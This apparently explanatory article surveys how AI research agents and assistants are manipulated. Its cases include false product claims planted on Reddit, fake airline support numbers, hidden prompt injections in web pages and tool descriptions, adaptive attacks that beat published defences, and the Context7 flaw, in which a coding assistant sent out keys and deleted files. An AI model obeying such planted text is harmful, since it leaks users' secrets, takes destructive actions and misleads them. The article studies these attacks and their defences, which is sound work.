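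overall rate = chance of receiving the text × chance of naming the product after receiving it

The chance that false text reaches an agent's report is the chance that the agent receives it multiplied by the chance that the agent then repeats it. For STORM, this is 0.762 × 0.486 = 0.37. The first chance depends mainly on the search results, and the second depends on the agent's design, which a developer can change. Co-STORM adds every search preview to its notes, and it cited an altered page every time it received one. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which removed some of the false text.

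Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%.

The results also varied by product type. After receiving text about an invented roadside assistance company, Co-STORM named it in 67% of reports and STORM named it in all of them. For an invented cryptocurrency, Co-STORM did so in 30% of reports and STORM in none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treats unknown cryptocurrencies as less credible, but each topic had only 11 to 33 questions.

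In a second test, the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short previews. The researchers added a passage of about 130 words to three threads per topic. Reports named the product in 18–31% of all runs, and in 30–53% of runs where the agent received the passage. The passage made up at most 3.9% of the text the agent retrieved, but typically more than a tenth of the thread it was in, because the median thread had only about 1,000 words.

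Several choices probably made the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers picked their target pages from records of the agents' own searches, which an outsider would not have. In the main test, they assumed that Google would include the false sentence in its short preview of the page and that no moderator would delete the sentence first. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reports, and a current model might be more cautious. On the other hand, the researchers put the text in what they considered the least favourable position on the page, and moderators do miss things. On Chinese Wikipedia, one editor's hundreds of false articles about Russian history went unnoticed for more than a decade.

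### A supplement that does not exist

After an early draft of the paper came out, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this kind of manipulation there. Zhang and colleagues then tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about compounds with little reliable evidence behind them. US regulators have not approved most of these compounds. The false text promoted a nonexistent compound.

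Co-STORM received the text in 99 runs (21.5%) and named the fake compound in 46 reports, or 10% of all runs. It therefore named the compound in 46.5% of the runs where it received the text, close to the 50.6% in the main test. The agent was about as easily misled as before, but it reached an altered page less often because the questions were more varied.

The paper describes these reports as recommending the compound, but the researchers counted any report that named it. The report they print as an example says that some users had switched to the compound for better energy and recovery. A reader might well take that as a recommendation, but it is weaker than advice to buy.

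In the main test, questions about ordinary muscle-building and weight-loss supplements almost never led the agent to an altered page. People asking about obscure compounds may be at greater risk because few medical websites discuss them, so the agent has to rely on Reddit.

### Commercial research agents

Zhang and colleagues did not attack any commercial product because OpenAI and Google run their agents' searches on their own servers, where outsiders cannot alter the results. The only other way was to put false claims on real websites, which the researchers considered unethical.

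The researchers could only count which pages the commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions. Of the 5,157 citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research reports, 12.1% were to user-generated content, or three to four per report. Gemini cited one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity for 19 different questions. Only 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) were to user-generated content.

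The count shows that Gemini's agent relies on pages a stranger could change, but it doesn't measure how often the agent would repeat a false claim from one. OpenAI's low figure is encouraging, though its agent may have read Reddit threads without citing them. In a separate study, Mochizuki and colleagues (2025) found that outsiders could easily modify 7–30% of the sources cited by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

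### Blocking editable sites

The simplest defence is to stop the agent from reading sites that anyone can edit, so that a claim planted on one of them can't reach it directly. Zhang and colleagues removed eight such sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, from Co-STORM's search results and reran all 176 questions.

The measured losses were small. Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5, and its reports had 12.9 citations instead of 14.9. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average grade fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A score for source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

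According to the paper's abstract, blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports", which is a strong description of a loss of 0.04 points. The researchers argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and do not capture the value of first-hand experience. They may be right, since a customer who has spent an hour trying to cancel Xfinity may know things that the company's help page leaves out, and a report without that advice could still read well. But the study did not measure this, so it is unknown how much blocking harms the reports. The harm could also be greater for OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question.

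A developer could block sites like Reddit for some kinds of question and allow them for others. Blocking Reddit loses almost nothing when the question is about the minimum wage, but owners' comments there may be the best evidence available on which vacuum cleaner breaks down after a year. Any fixed list of blocked sites will still miss smaller forums and hacked pages on trusted sites.

### Checking what goes in and what comes out

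A more selective defence would let the agent read Reddit but remove the planted text. Training a model to ignore commands does not help here, because the planted text contains no commands.

Some filters look for text with high perplexity, meaning that a language model rates it as improbable. They can catch older attacks that relied on strings of garbled words. Zhang and colleagues tried three such methods on 300 search previews with false text and 300 without. The altered previews were slightly more fluent than the ordinary ones, so a standard filter would throw out real comments, with their slang and typing errors, and keep the advertisement. Reversing the filter would not help much, because the best method, given one preview of each kind, would pick the altered one about two thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing.

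A language model could instead read each page and judge whether somebody was trying to manipulate the answer. The researchers estimated that checking only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, and checking every page would add 33–61%. They did not report how many planted claims such a check would catch. An extra 7–11% seems acceptable for questions about health or money, so this defence is worth testing. However, it could wrongly flag honest advice, which often mentions products by name.

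Manipulation did not make the finished report stand out, because the agent had changed only a sentence or two and had written them in its usual style. The researchers compared each successfully manipulated report with a clean one on the same question, using a similarity score where 1 means identical in meaning. The averages ranged from 0.86 to 0.89, while clean reports on different questions within a topic scored 0.72 to 0.80.

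That comparison favours the attack somewhat, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a stricter test. But a developer would not normally have a clean report to compare against.

Checking the facts might work better than checking the style. For example, a search for Sol Azteca's address or opening hours should find little beyond the planted sentence. The researchers did not test this. Checking facts would also slow the agent down and could exclude a newly opened restaurant.

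### Weighing a source's interest in the answer

Instead of blocking whole sites, a system could give each page a weight according to how reliable it is, or according to what its author stands to gain. Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a way to flag hidden conflicts of interest before the model writes its answer. A reviewer rates each page from 0 to 1 on four points:

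- **I**, how much the publisher stands to gain from the answer
- **A**, how strongly the page argues for one side
- **O**, how well it hides the publisher's interest
- **P**, how independent it appears

page score = (I × A × O × P)^(1/4)

A blog that earns a commission on the vacuum cleaners it reviews but barely mentions this might be rated 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which gives a score of 0.87. If the blog disclosed its commissions fully, O would be 0 and so would the score. A score of 0 means only that the page has no hidden interest of the kind the score is meant to find, so the review could still be inaccurate.

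The score depends on both the page and the question. A vacuum cleaner manufacturer has little reason to mislead readers about which batteries its product takes, but a strong reason to mislead them about which brand is best. Given the score, the system can use the page as is, use it with a note about the publisher's interest, leave it out, or send it to a person for review.

Zhou and Qian tried the ratings on 200 real pages found for 20 questions. Of the 186 pages that reviewers could rate, 72 (39%) scored at least 0.50. The share was 55% for product questions and for software questions, and about 20% for health, finance and local services.

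Leaving out flagged pages removes a lot of evidence. The next table shows how much remains at three cut-off scores, with higher-ranked pages given more weight.

| Leave out pages scoring at least | Evidence that remains | Questions with three or more pages left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 45.9% | 17 of 20 |
| 0.50 | 61.7% | 19 of 20 |
| 0.60 | 79.5% | 20 of 20 |

At the middle setting, the system would lose well over a third of its evidence, including reviews that may be accurate despite the commission. Keeping a page and telling the reader about the publisher's interest would avoid this loss, but the study did not test that option. It also did not have a model write any answers, so nobody knows whether the method improves them. Only one person rated each page, and no program has yet been shown to assign the ratings automatically.

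The method works better for commission-funded reviews than for planted comments. An anonymous Reddit user who praises Sol Azteca has no visible connection to the restaurant. If the reviewer rates the user's interest as 0, the score is 0 and the comment passes. Zhou and Qian would send pages with missing information to a person for review, but almost every Reddit comment is anonymous, so people could have an enormous number of comments to review.

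Weighting sources by reliability helps most when two pages disagree, because the system can follow the better one. But the Sol Azteca sentence contradicted nothing, since it only added a name to a list and a report has room for several restaurants. To keep the name out, the system would need a minimum standard of evidence for each recommendation as well as a ranking of sources.

### Bad recommendations without an attack on the AI

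Many reports of bad recommendations from chatbots in everyday use do not show that anyone manipulated an AI system. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, once recommended adding glue to pizza sauce. The source was an 11-year-old Reddit joke, written long before the feature existed. *ChatGPT Keeps Telling People 404 Media Can Solve Their Tech Support Problems* (Koebler, 2026) describes a flood of emails to a news site from people whom ChatGPT had sent there for help. There is no sign that anyone planted that advice, and the small newsroom had nothing to gain from it.

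The best figures on shopping come from a November 2026 test by the company Podqi. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands, whether they shipped abroad and what their regional websites were (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). The test produced 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*).

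Podqi counted a website as risky if it impersonated a real shop, posed as a shop that had closed, or sold imitations. Perplexity showed at least one risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site.

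The owners of these shops clearly meant to deceive customers, but the published figures do not show that they also tried to influence chatbots. A fake shop may have matched the question better than any other page. Risky answers were more common for small brands and for questions about regional websites, which fits this explanation because there are fewer genuine pages to choose from. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) similarly describes AI bots as "accidentally" steering shoppers to scam sites.

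Another shopping case is harder to classify. *ChatGPT empoisonné* (Baba Aissa, 2026) summarises a June 2026 Guardian report on scammers whose copies of a well-known brand's shop appeared in ChatGPT's answers. The article presents this as poisoning, but the real brand had disappeared. With the obvious correct result gone, the copies may have needed little help to replace it.

A shopper loses the same money whether the system chose badly from ordinary results or someone shaped the results on purpose, but the difference matters to a developer. In the first case, the developer can have the system check how old a shop's website is or whether the brand still exists. In the second, the person shaping the results will look for ways around each new check.

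### Fake support numbers

The clearest evidence of deliberate manipulation comes from a campaign discovered by the security company Aurascape and described in a December 2025 press release on Business Wire. Scammers put false airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. According to Aurascape, they also arranged the text so that language models could easily quote it, which suggests that they had AI systems in mind.

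The effect on answers was less clear. In several of Aurascape's tests, the AI systems gave the correct number even though they had also drawn on pages containing a false one.

A larger operation came to light in September 2026 under the name Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, detected active attacks on 374 brands. Most were airlines, travel platforms and banks, including Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. The scammers used generative engine optimization (GEO) and disguised their phone numbers to get past filters. Someone who asked a chatbot how to cancel a flight could receive the number of a convincing call centre that charged far more than the official fee.

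This is good evidence that people are trying to manipulate AI answers for money, but weaker evidence of how often they succeed. The account comes from the researchers themselves, and 374 is the number of brands under attack. Globes does not report what share of chatbot answers contained a false phone number or how many people called one.

Google ruled the researchers' report out of scope for its bug bounty programme. OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because its model's answers vary from one query to the next. This is a poor reason to dismiss such a report. If a false number appears in 10% of answers, someone who asks the question three times has a 73% chance of never seeing it (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). To find out how common the problem is, OpenAI would need to ask many times and count the false answers.

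Dark Sourcery also exposes weaknesses in several of the defences. Blocking Reddit would not have been enough, because thousands of new posts appeared each day on government and university websites as well as on social media. A system that gives extra trust to the government and university sites would have been easier to fool. Deleting the posts did not solve the problem either, because AI systems could still find archived copies online.

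Requiring two sources to agree would probably have blocked the payout on the false war map, but it is also less useful here because one scammer can put the same phone number on a hundred pages. Lasker described the false numbers as "corroborated by multiple sources". An AI system would need to establish that its sources are independent, which is hard to do with anonymous posts.

Phone numbers have a more direct solution. The official website is the best source for an airline's number, as it is for a passport fee, so an assistant could take the number only from there. Recommendations for restaurants, supplements and vacuum cleaners have no such official source, and the independent opinions that buyers want are often on pages that anyone can edit.

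## Hidden instructions in web pages

A false phone number on a web page can change what an AI system tells its user, but an instruction on the page can also change what the system does, which is called indirect prompt injection.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), which later studies usually cite for the idea.

### From a web page to an action

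Suppose a web page with a recipe for lentil soup also contains a request, in white letters on a white background, that any AI system reading the page add a fact about penguins to its answer. When a user asks an assistant to summarise the recipe, software fetches the page and converts it to plain text, which removes the colours. The request now looks like any other line between the ingredients and the method.

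The software then joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the recipe into one sequence of text. It usually labels the parts, but the labels are in the same sequence, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them. The model has also learned from a great many examples to follow requests, so it may follow the one hidden in the recipe and end its summary with a fact about penguins.

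An agent's actions also begin as text. To send an email, the model writes a tool call, which is a short passage in a fixed format that names the email tool and gives an address and a message. Other software then carries out the call. That software can check that the call is valid, but it normally cannot tell whether the user's request or the recipe page led to it.

The harm that hidden instructions can do depends on the AI assistant's tools. If the assistant can only summarise, the hidden text can spoil or slant the summary. If it can also read and send email, the text could make it forward private messages to a stranger, and if it has a saved payment card, the text could make it buy something. The security company Forcepoint, quoted in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, rates a browser assistant that can only summarise as "low-risk" and one that can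 send emails, run commands or make payments as "a high-impact target".

Some website owners already use hidden instructions to try to obtain payments. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found pages with instructions to make a donation, buy a pair of running shoes or send $5,000 to an online payment account.

### How common hidden instructions are

Hidden instructions are rare on the public web, and most of them do not seem to aim at theft. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discuss the attack.

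Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. They appeared on 9,676 pages, or about 8 in every million, across only 285 websites. The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two catalogues of internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. The table shows the aims of these instructions. The shares add up to more than 100% because some instructions had more than one aim.

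| Apparent aim | Instructions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 27% |
| Reveal that a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 20% |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 0.1% |

Khodayari and colleagues did not count pranks separately, so the table does not show exactly what share of the instructions were harmless. They class disruption as offensive, though some of it is mostly a nuisance, such as a site owner trying to make an uninvited scraper return random numbers. A smaller group of 157 instructions contained commands such as deleting a database, which could do serious damage if an agent were able to run them.

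In Common Crawl, 81% of the instructions came from the website's own operator, and only 220 (1.8%) were in comments or other user contributions. People who plant false claims on Reddit, by contrast, rely on someone else's popular page. Those who wrote the instructions often copied each other, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

About half of the instructions were in HTTP headers, information that a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. An AI system that passes only the page's text to its model would leave these out. Many of the others were in comments in the page's code, in text the same colour as the background, or underneath other elements.

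The researchers then tested 100 different instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed-source models, such as OpenAI's. In six cases, a model flagged the instruction and still followed it.

Models followed the hidden instructions in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 1.1% when given its full code, probably because the code shows that the text is hidden. The rate was lowest, at 0.2%, with the raw server response, but a quarter of those runs ended in errors, mainly because the input was too long for some models. These tests cover only summaries, and an agent with tools could be easier or harder to mislead.

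Google also searched Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain 2–3 billion pages each. Its researchers looked for common injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, such as a request to change the assistant's tone, and some helpful guidance, such as a request to add context to a summary. They also found self-promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files.

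Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. A rise from 100 to 132 would be much less worrying than one from 100,000 to 132,000. Google gave no figure for the share that was harmless, though it attributed most of the injections to individual site owners running experiments or pranks. It did not test whether any AI system followed the injected instructions.

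Unit 42 drew on its company's monitoring of web traffic and described twelve cases in detail. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, which accounted for 28.6% of detections and which Unit 42 rates as low severity. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, and attempts to trigger unauthorised payments made up 6.2%. These shares are much more alarming than those Khodayari and colleagues reported, but Unit 42 did not publish totals, and a security company's monitoring may pick up more dangerous sites than a general archive.

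In one of Unit 42's cases, the page for a scam "military glasses" ad contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it. The page's author had hidden them in different ways, presumably hoping that at least one would work. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad-review system.

None of the three investigations showed a deployed agent following instructions from a page found on the public web. All three probably missed some attacks. Common Crawl leaves out most social media, a phrase search misses unusual wording, and a site can show its instructions only to visitors that look like AI agents. Victims could also fail to notice successful attacks.

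There is firmer evidence that injection can work through email. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, an attack that exploited a 2025 security flaw and used a poisoned email to extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

### Getting the page found

A hidden instruction does nothing until an AI system reads it, and many experiments skip this step by placing the instruction directly in the model's input. Chang and colleagues tested whether a search would retrieve malicious text from 11 document collections, on subjects such as news, finance and science. When they added a malicious text to a collection and asked ordinary questions, the search never returned it, because genuine documents on the subject always matched the question better.

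In one study, researchers got planted text into the top results for a chosen question almost every time. They divided the text into two parts, one containing the instruction and the other a short string of words that made the text match the question. They found this string by repeatedly testing candidates on the model that measures similarity of meaning. The method worked with all eight similarity models they tried and cost as little as $0.21 per question.

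In a test of a complete attack on a group of cooperating agents with access to a mailbox, a single poisoned email, retrieved in response to an ordinary question about a common subject, led OpenAI's GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in about 80% of trials. GPT-4o is an old model, so the rate is probably lower for current ones. The retrieval result depends less on the age of the model that writes the answer, because the search happens before that model reads anything.

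The method works only if the attacker can guess roughly what the user will ask and has access to the same similarity model. It applies to collections that software searches by meaning, such as a company's documents or a mailbox, but web search engines also use other signals, including links between sites.

Attackers can also manipulate search engines so that their pages rank higher and agents are more likely to find them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that did this, both found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. An attacker does not need a search engine if a user opens the page and asks the browser's assistant to summarise it.

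### Cleaning and filtering the text

Most of these instructions are invisible to people, so an obvious defence is to delete whatever a human visitor would not see. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested this on 6,200 artificial social-media-style pages, using four older open models. The pages hid their instructions in five ways, including invisible characters and image descriptions for blind users.

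Without defences, the models followed hidden instructions 24.9% of the time on average. Removing hidden page elements reduced this to 13.1%. That step had little effect on instructions that used invisible characters, but separately standardising the characters cut the rate for those instructions from 23.2% to 7.8%. Using both steps and requiring the model to cite a passage for every sentence reduced the overall average to 4.7%. The two cleaning steps lowered the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points.

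The software should delete the hidden sentence before converting the rest of the page to plain text. Ordinary conversion can keep that sentence and discard the evidence that it was hidden. Deleting it first is therefore consistent with the finding that models obeyed more often when they received plain text.

Cleaning cannot remove instructions that people can see. Visible commands caused about half of the remaining failures in Guo and Wei's test, and 37.8% of the injections in Unit 42's data were visible, some in page footers that few people read.

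A detector also tries to catch visible instructions by judging whether a passage looks like an injection. Simple detectors search for known phrases, but attackers can replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, split a sentence between page elements or write it in another language. Unit 42 found all three tricks on the scam advertisement's page. A language model can recognize some of these tricks. But in the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, even the closed-source models, which had not been asked to look for injections, pointed them out in only 25.1% of runs.

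Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose one catches every injection and wrongly flags one clean page in a thousand. At the rate found in Common Crawl, a million pages would produce 8 correct warnings and about 1,000 false ones. An agent that skipped the flagged pages would lose little, since it could usually find the same information elsewhere. This would mainly affect people researching AI security, because articles about prompt injection are full of example injections.

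### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. In this approach, often called an instruction hierarchy, the developer's rules come first, the user's requests second, and text from web pages and tools last. The training examples include pages with planted commands, and the model is trained to ignore those commands and continue the user's task, such as summarizing a recipe.

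The ranking has to allow for exceptions. If a user asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, the agent should follow them, but only as far as installing the program requires. A command on the same page to upload the user's passwords might look like another installation step. The model has to judge what the user meant to authorise, and it can get this wrong.

Developers often test such defences on a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that these tests show little, because a real attacker can study the defence and adjust. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers.

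Their attacks used a program that proposed a piece of text, measured how close it came to succeeding, then kept the most promising versions and changed them again. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. All 12 defences failed, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original reports for most had put attackers' success rates close to zero.

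Two of the defences are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting marks which text to trust, and prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the web page. Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not stop this attack, because the malicious task appeared to serve that request.

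These results do not mean that 90% of malicious web pages would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internal workings. The author of a web page usually gets no feedback from a stranger's assistant. But anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant and test attacks on it before publishing the page, so a low success rate for old attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence will withstand a determined attacker.

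### Published rates for recent models

Anthropic publishes injection test results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat compared the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

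The same model could therefore be safe in one product and easy to attack in another. The number of attempts also matters, since an attacker can easily publish many versions of a page.

Later models resisted injection much better. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injection when coding, using a computer and browsing. According to The Decoder, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates for two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, were 2.6% and 2.8%.

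This is a big improvement, but even if the 129 scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes would still be consistent with a true rate as high as about 2.3%. The browser result also applies only to Anthropic's own software, and another company's product built on the same model may not have the same safeguards. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

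The Opus 5 rates are a recent reference point, but they don't measure Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions of its most capable models on 9 November. Their system card has its own section on prompt injection, according to the contents list of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Keeping web pages away from decisions

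Developers who can't rule out that a model will obey a hidden instruction can still limit what happens if it does. Debenedetti and colleagues took this approach in CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind. CaMeL builds on an earlier pattern by the programmer Simon Willison, in which one model plans and acts while another reads untrusted text.

*CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends CaMeL, explains how the original design works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a museum's Saturday opening hours on its website and email them to a friend, Priya.

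1. The planning model reads the user's request but not the website. It writes a short program with four steps: fetch the page, extract the hours, look up Priya's address in the user's contacts and send the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and fetches the page.
3. A second model reads the page and returns the hours. It has no tools and cannot send instructions to the planning model.
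4. The interpreter stores the hours with tags that record where they came from and who may see them.
5. Before the email goes out, a security policy checks the tool, the address, the message and their tags. It then allows or blocks the action.

If the museum's page contains a hidden command to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, the second model might follow it, but it can only return text in place of the opening hours. The program has no step that opens the inbox, and nothing on the page can add one.

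The tags protect against an attack that doesn't change the agent's plan. Suppose the user had asked the agent to email a booking form to the address on the museum's website, and an attacker had replaced that address. The agent would follow the correct plan but send the user's details to the wrong person. Because the address is tagged as coming from a web page, the policy can block the email, or a developer could set it to require the user's approval first.

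*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with sandboxing, which restricts a program's general permissions. A sandbox that allows email also allows a malicious email that looks plausible. CaMeL can block that email and allow others because it checks where each email's contents came from. It also works with models that the developer cannot retrain.

The design has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies, and strict ones will block some legitimate requests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that the plans use a restricted form of the programming language Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance that private data cannot leak. *CaMeLoT* proposes formal checks on a plan before it runs.

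CaMeL also works better for tasks whose steps can be planned in advance. The request about the museum determines every step, so the planning model doesn't need to see the page. A deep-research agent usually chooses its next search after reading the results of the last one. If web text influences that choice, an attacker can influence it too. A developer could let such an agent read freely but give it no access to email, payments or private files, which would leave an attacker much less to gain.

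Neither design stops false information. If the museum's page gives the wrong opening hours, the second model will extract them correctly, the policy will allow the email as an ordinary message to a friend, and Priya will arrive when the museum is closed. The tags record that the hours came from the museum's website, not whether they are right. A hidden instruction could have the same effect by making the second model return a different time.

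## Documentation and tool servers that change after approval

A tool server is a service that offers an AI agent functions or data, such as a way to send email or search a software manual. Tool servers get a little more scrutiny than websites, because a user or developer picks and approves each one. Someone who asks an assistant for a museum's opening hours, by contrast, has probably never vetted the museum's website. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. In July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

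Users typically approve a tool server once, when they connect it, but its operator can keep changing it for as long as the agent uses it.

### What the user approves

When an agent connects to a server, its client software requests a list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, sets out what each entry contains, mainly a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema defining the inputs the tool accepts. The example tool, "get_weather", is described as "Get current weather information for a location" and takes a city name or zip code.

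The client gives the model a description of each tool, and the model uses these descriptions to decide which tool to call. The descriptions are therefore also a live source. Because the model has no separate channel for data, it may follow a command in a description just as it may follow one hidden in a web page. The command in the description reaches the model before the model has called any tool.

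After a tool is approved, its operator can rewrite its description, release a new version of the program behind it, or return different answers without changing either. Approving the weather tool in March therefore does not establish what its description, program or answers will be in June.

### Context7

Context7, a tool server run by the company Upstash, supplies current documentation to coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code. Libraries, the packages of ready-made code that programmers build on, change often, and a model may have learned an old version. Context7's README gives this as the reason for the service.

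Some developers treat that documentation as ground truth. Awesome Copilot's ready-made instruction *Context7-aware development* has coding agents consult Context7 whenever a task depends on "authoritative, current" documentation that the project lacks. The instruction covers security-critical code, such as login systems and encryption, and is meant to save users from having to request each lookup.

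Context7 also let library maintainers add custom instructions to help AI assistants use their documentation, such as a warning to avoid an obsolete function. But anyone with a GitHub account could register a library, and Context7 passed the instructions on unchanged. A stranger's text therefore reached the agent alongside genuine documentation, from a server the user had approved.

Researchers at the security company Noma demonstrated the danger with a poisoned library entry. When a coding assistant looked up the library, it followed instructions to collect files of passwords and keys, send them to the researchers' repository and delete local files as a supposed cleanup, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. The assistant already had access to the victim's computer, so the attacker didn't need it.

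Noma reported the flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that cleaned the custom instructions and added other safeguards. Noma's findings became public in March. Infosecurity Magazine reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The flaw did not get an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) until 18 August, almost six months after the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026) gives a severity of 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The finders had called the flaw critical, and Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) also lists it as critical, at 9. NVD's score comes from the security company VulnCheck, and the database's own staff had not assessed the flaw. VulnCheck rated the harm to Context7 as none and the harm to connected systems as high. It also considered that an attacker needs an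 account and that a user has to make a request. These details are more useful than the overall score, because the harm depends on what the connected agent can do.

Context7 also uses a two-stage filter for prompt injection and a trust score that affects how libraries rank, according to *Quality and Safety in Context7*, an article by Shannon, one of its engineers. For code repositories, the score uses signals such as the age of the owner's account, followers and stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Noma's researchers warned that attackers can manipulate such signals. A library can also get a "verified" checkmark if its owner claims it, which shows who controls the entry but not whether that person is honest.

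### A census of changing servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), published in September, is a census of all 21,643 servers in the official public MCP registry, where people publish servers for others to install. Kraishan compared successive versions of each server in an August copy of the registry, looking for changes in its description, its software packages and the addresses of any remotely hosted services.

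Only 8,900 servers had more than one version and could be compared. Kraishan gives percentages of that group, and the last column below converts them to shares of the whole registry.

| Change between versions | Servers | Share of servers with several versions | Share of all servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change in description, packages or remote addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| At least one "silent" change | about 3,610 | 40.6% | 16.7% |
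| Description rewritten | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Remote service moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Kraishan calls a change silent if a server's identifiers stay the same while its meaning or destination changes. Unlike a silent edit to a web page, each change in the census appeared in a new version record, so anyone who compared the records could find it. Kraishan objects that nothing alerts the people who have already installed the server.

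The definition also counts every rewritten description as a silent change, even if the publisher only corrected a typo. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had at least one rewritten description. The 40.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many servers changed in a way that matters to users.

The 370 moves to a different host are more serious, because requests sent under the old name may now go to a computer that someone else controls. Kraishan thinks most were routine, such as a switch to a new hosting company. But the registry does not distinguish routine moves from takeovers, and users would have trouble doing so too.

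Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Many publishers were probably tidying up a new listing, but even a careful review on the day of publication could be out of date by that evening.

The census could not measure changes to the definitions of individual tools, the text that most affects a model's behavior. None of the registry's 72,606 version records contain these definitions, and its descriptions only summarize whole servers. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from public source code and found no obvious hidden commands in them. However, the search could have missed disguised commands, and the operator of a remote server can run code that differs from what they publish.

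### Why silent changes don't explain the security problems

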